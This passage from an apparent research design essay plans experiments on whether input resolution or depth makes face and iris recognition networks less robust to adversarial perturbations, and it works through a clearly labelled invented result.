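Testing with random noise would show whether larger inputs make networks less robust in general or only more exposed to aligned changes. To first order, noise with standard deviation σ at each value typically turns the embedding by σ‖g‖<sub>2</sub>, without the factor of √d, so the exponent on d should be higher by exactly 1 for noise. De Palma and colleagues proved a related result for wide untrained networks: along any one direction fixed in advance, the decision very probably stays the same over a distance that grows as √d, which is a constant change per value. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that tolerance to noise provably rises with input dimension for linear classifiers, and that most practical networks fail only under very strong noise.

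Noise that strong can obscure the face. If an attack needs 0.8 steps per value on a 112-pixel crop, the first-order estimate for noise is 194 times as much, or 155 steps. The experiment should instead add noise of one or two steps, record how far the embedding turns and extrapolate from M. It must also add the noise after any resizing. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* proves that smoothing an image while shrinking it removes noise, so noise added earlier would make small inputs look robust.

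### Matching accuracy and weights

Networks given more detailed images may be better at recognising people, and this could itself affect their robustness. In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026), clean accuracy explained about 79% of the differences between architectures in robustness to changes in image scale, and the number of weights explained almost nothing more. That study did not test attacks. Shoji, Ogino and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Deep Iris Feature Extractor at Arbitrary Resolutions*, report that iris networks trained on sharp images lose accuracy on low-resolution ones. Training on a mixture of resolutions helps, but lowers accuracy on sharp images, so using one network trained for all sizes would not give a neutral comparison.

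The researchers can save each network at several points during training and compare versions that have the same genuine accept rate. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of accuracy require much larger gradients, so stopping the better networks early would make them look robust. The researchers should therefore run a second comparison in which they weaken the better networks by giving them fewer training photographs. They should also report the unmatched results, because higher accuracy may be a real benefit of higher resolution.

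Deeper networks also have more weights. At equal width, the 98-layer network has eight times as many blocks as the 14-layer one, and those blocks contain about eight times as many weights. Widening the 14-layer network by a factor of √8 (about 2.8) gives it a similar number. If this wide network is as robust as the 98-layer one, and both differ in robustness from the narrow 14-layer one, the apparent effect of depth comes from the number of weights.

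### Two resolutions in one iris image

A face crop normally gains height and width together, whereas software can set the angular and radial resolution of an unwrapped iris separately. Four shapes are enough to tell their effects apart:

| Angular samples | Radial samples | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 8,192 |
| 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| 256 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 512 | 64 | 32,768 |

If only the number of input values matters, the two middle shapes should be equally robust. If they are not, the difference must come from the texture along each direction or from the filters. To rule out the filters, the first-layer filters should scale separately with the input's height and width, so that each covers the same part of the iris in all four shapes.

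The camera's resolution limits how much detail extra samples can add in either direction. In a photograph where the iris has an inner radius of 40 pixels and an outer radius of 100, the inner edge is about 251 pixels long and the outer edge about 628. Taking 512 samples along the inner edge mostly interpolates between pixels, while taking 512 along the outer edge still loses some detail. The ring is only 60 pixels wide, so 64 radial samples add nothing beyond what the camera recorded. Comparing perturbations between regions of the same images where extra samples add detail and regions where they don't would add little work to the copied-pixel test.

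### An invented result, worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the 60 ordinarily trained face networks give these results for dodging. Each number is the typical change per value (the square root of γ), in steps out of 255, averaged over five networks.

| Layers | 56 × 56 | 112 × 112 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 26 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
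| 50 | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 98 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

The regression gives b<sub>L</sub> = 0.04, b<sub>d</sub> = −0.74 and b<sub>Ld</sub> = −0.01. If networks of the same design differ by about 7%, the 95% intervals are ±0.05, ±0.03 and ±0.03. The 98-layer networks therefore withstand between 1% less and 9% more change per value than the 14-layer ones, which makes the depth view unlikely within this range. Input size has a large effect, because the change a network withstands falls by a factor of 2.8 from the smallest crops to the largest.

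The exponent of −0.74 is clearly different from both 0 and −1, so the main grid alone does not settle why size matters. The controls give:

| Test | Exponent on L | Exponent on d |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed photographs, ordinary training | 0.04 | −0.74 |
| The same, at equal genuine accept rates | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Detailed photographs, adversarial training | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| Copied pixels, ordinary training | 0.01 | −0.97 |
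| Copied pixels, adversarial training | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Detailed photographs, attack on whole blocks | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Detailed photographs, random noise | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Untrained networks | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Fixed Gabor filters, copied pixels | – | −0.02 |

When images are enlarged by copying pixels, the exponent is close to −1 even though the images contain no more detail, so unavoidable geometry is not the cause. The Gabor matcher remains robust on the same images, which suggests that the measurement is not at fault. Untrained networks already show the full effect. The loss of robustness disappears when the attack has to change whole blocks of pixels, so the loss depends on fine patterns in the perturbation.

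The gradient measurements explain why detailed photographs give −0.74 instead of −1. Suppose G grows as d to the power 0.45 and M as d to the power 0.08. Since γ = M²/G², the expected exponent is

2 × (0.08 − 0.45) = −0.74.

From the smallest crops to the largest, the embedding becomes 3.5 times as easy to turn but has to turn 1.25 times as far, so the extra detail offsets part of the damage from larger gradients. The exponent for noise is 0.99 above the exponent for attacks, which also fits.

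From these invented data, we would conclude that input dimension, acting through the gradients, causes most of the difference between the ordinary networks, and that depth has little effect. Adversarial training nearly removes the effect of input dimension for copied pixels and halves it for detailed photographs.

If the copied pixels had given an exponent of 0 and the detailed photographs −0.74, the added detail would be the cause, perhaps because the networks had learned to rely on faint texture. An exponent of −0.5 on L at every image size would support the depth explanation, provided the wide 14-layer networks stayed as robust as the narrow ones. If the exponent on L were negative only for the largest crops, the receptive fields would be the first explanation to check.

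### What the experiment would leave open

The confidence intervals cover differences in random starting weights, not differences between datasets. Another set of people, another loss or a stricter false accept rate could change the exponents, and repeating the whole grid for each would take a lot of computation. The results would also apply only to convolutional residual networks with 14 to 98 layers. For vision transformers, a larger image means either more patches or larger ones, and each option needs its own experiment.

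The attack may also miss shorter perturbations, especially if deeper networks mask their gradients more. Attacking a sample of the networks with much longer searches and without gradients would reduce this risk but not remove it. Certificates could give a lower bound on the shortest successful perturbation, but for ordinary networks of this size the bound would probably be far too low to rank them.

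The experiment could reject the claim that geometry makes the loss unavoidable when pixels are copied, but it could not measure how robust the best possible face network would be on detailed photographs, because nobody knows the true distribution of faces or how far apart different people's images lie. Researchers could vary the intrinsic dimension directly by using artificial faces from a generator with a known number of controls, though these faces may be simpler than real ones.

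The whole-block test represents an attacker who can alter only the camera image better than the main grid does, although real resizing is less regular than copying pixels in blocks.
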